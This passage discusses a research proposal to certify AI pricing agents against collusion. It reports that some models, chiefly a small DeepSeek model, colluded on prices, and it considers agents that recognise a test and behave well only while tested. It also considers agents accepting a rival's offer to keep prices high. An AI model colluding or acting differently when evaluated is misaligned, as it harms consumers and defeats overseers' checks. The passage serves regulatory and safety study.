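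Another objection is that people can legally watch a competitor's prices and follow them, so software should be allowed to do the same. The researchers answer that the law tolerates this only because people find it hard to collude without talking, and that AI agents don't have this difficulty. Their argument depends on how well agents collude. Most of the evidence comes from a small DeepSeek model, and GPT-5.4 colluded less even without an instruction to avoid collusion.

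GPT-5.4 stopped colluding after one instruction was added to its prompt, which supports requiring certificates to cover the prompt. But shops may change their agents' prompts every week, and a new test each time would be expensive. Certifying a whole model would be cheaper but less informative about any particular shop's agent.

An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. They suggest using probes to look for signs that the agent knows it is being tested, though these would need checking as carefully as the probes for collusion.

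The proposal also does not cover messages between sellers, and the agents in the researchers' experiments had no channel. An agent that prices competitively without a channel might still accept a rival's offer to keep prices high. If an agent will have a channel once deployed, the test should include one, along with a rival that makes this offer.
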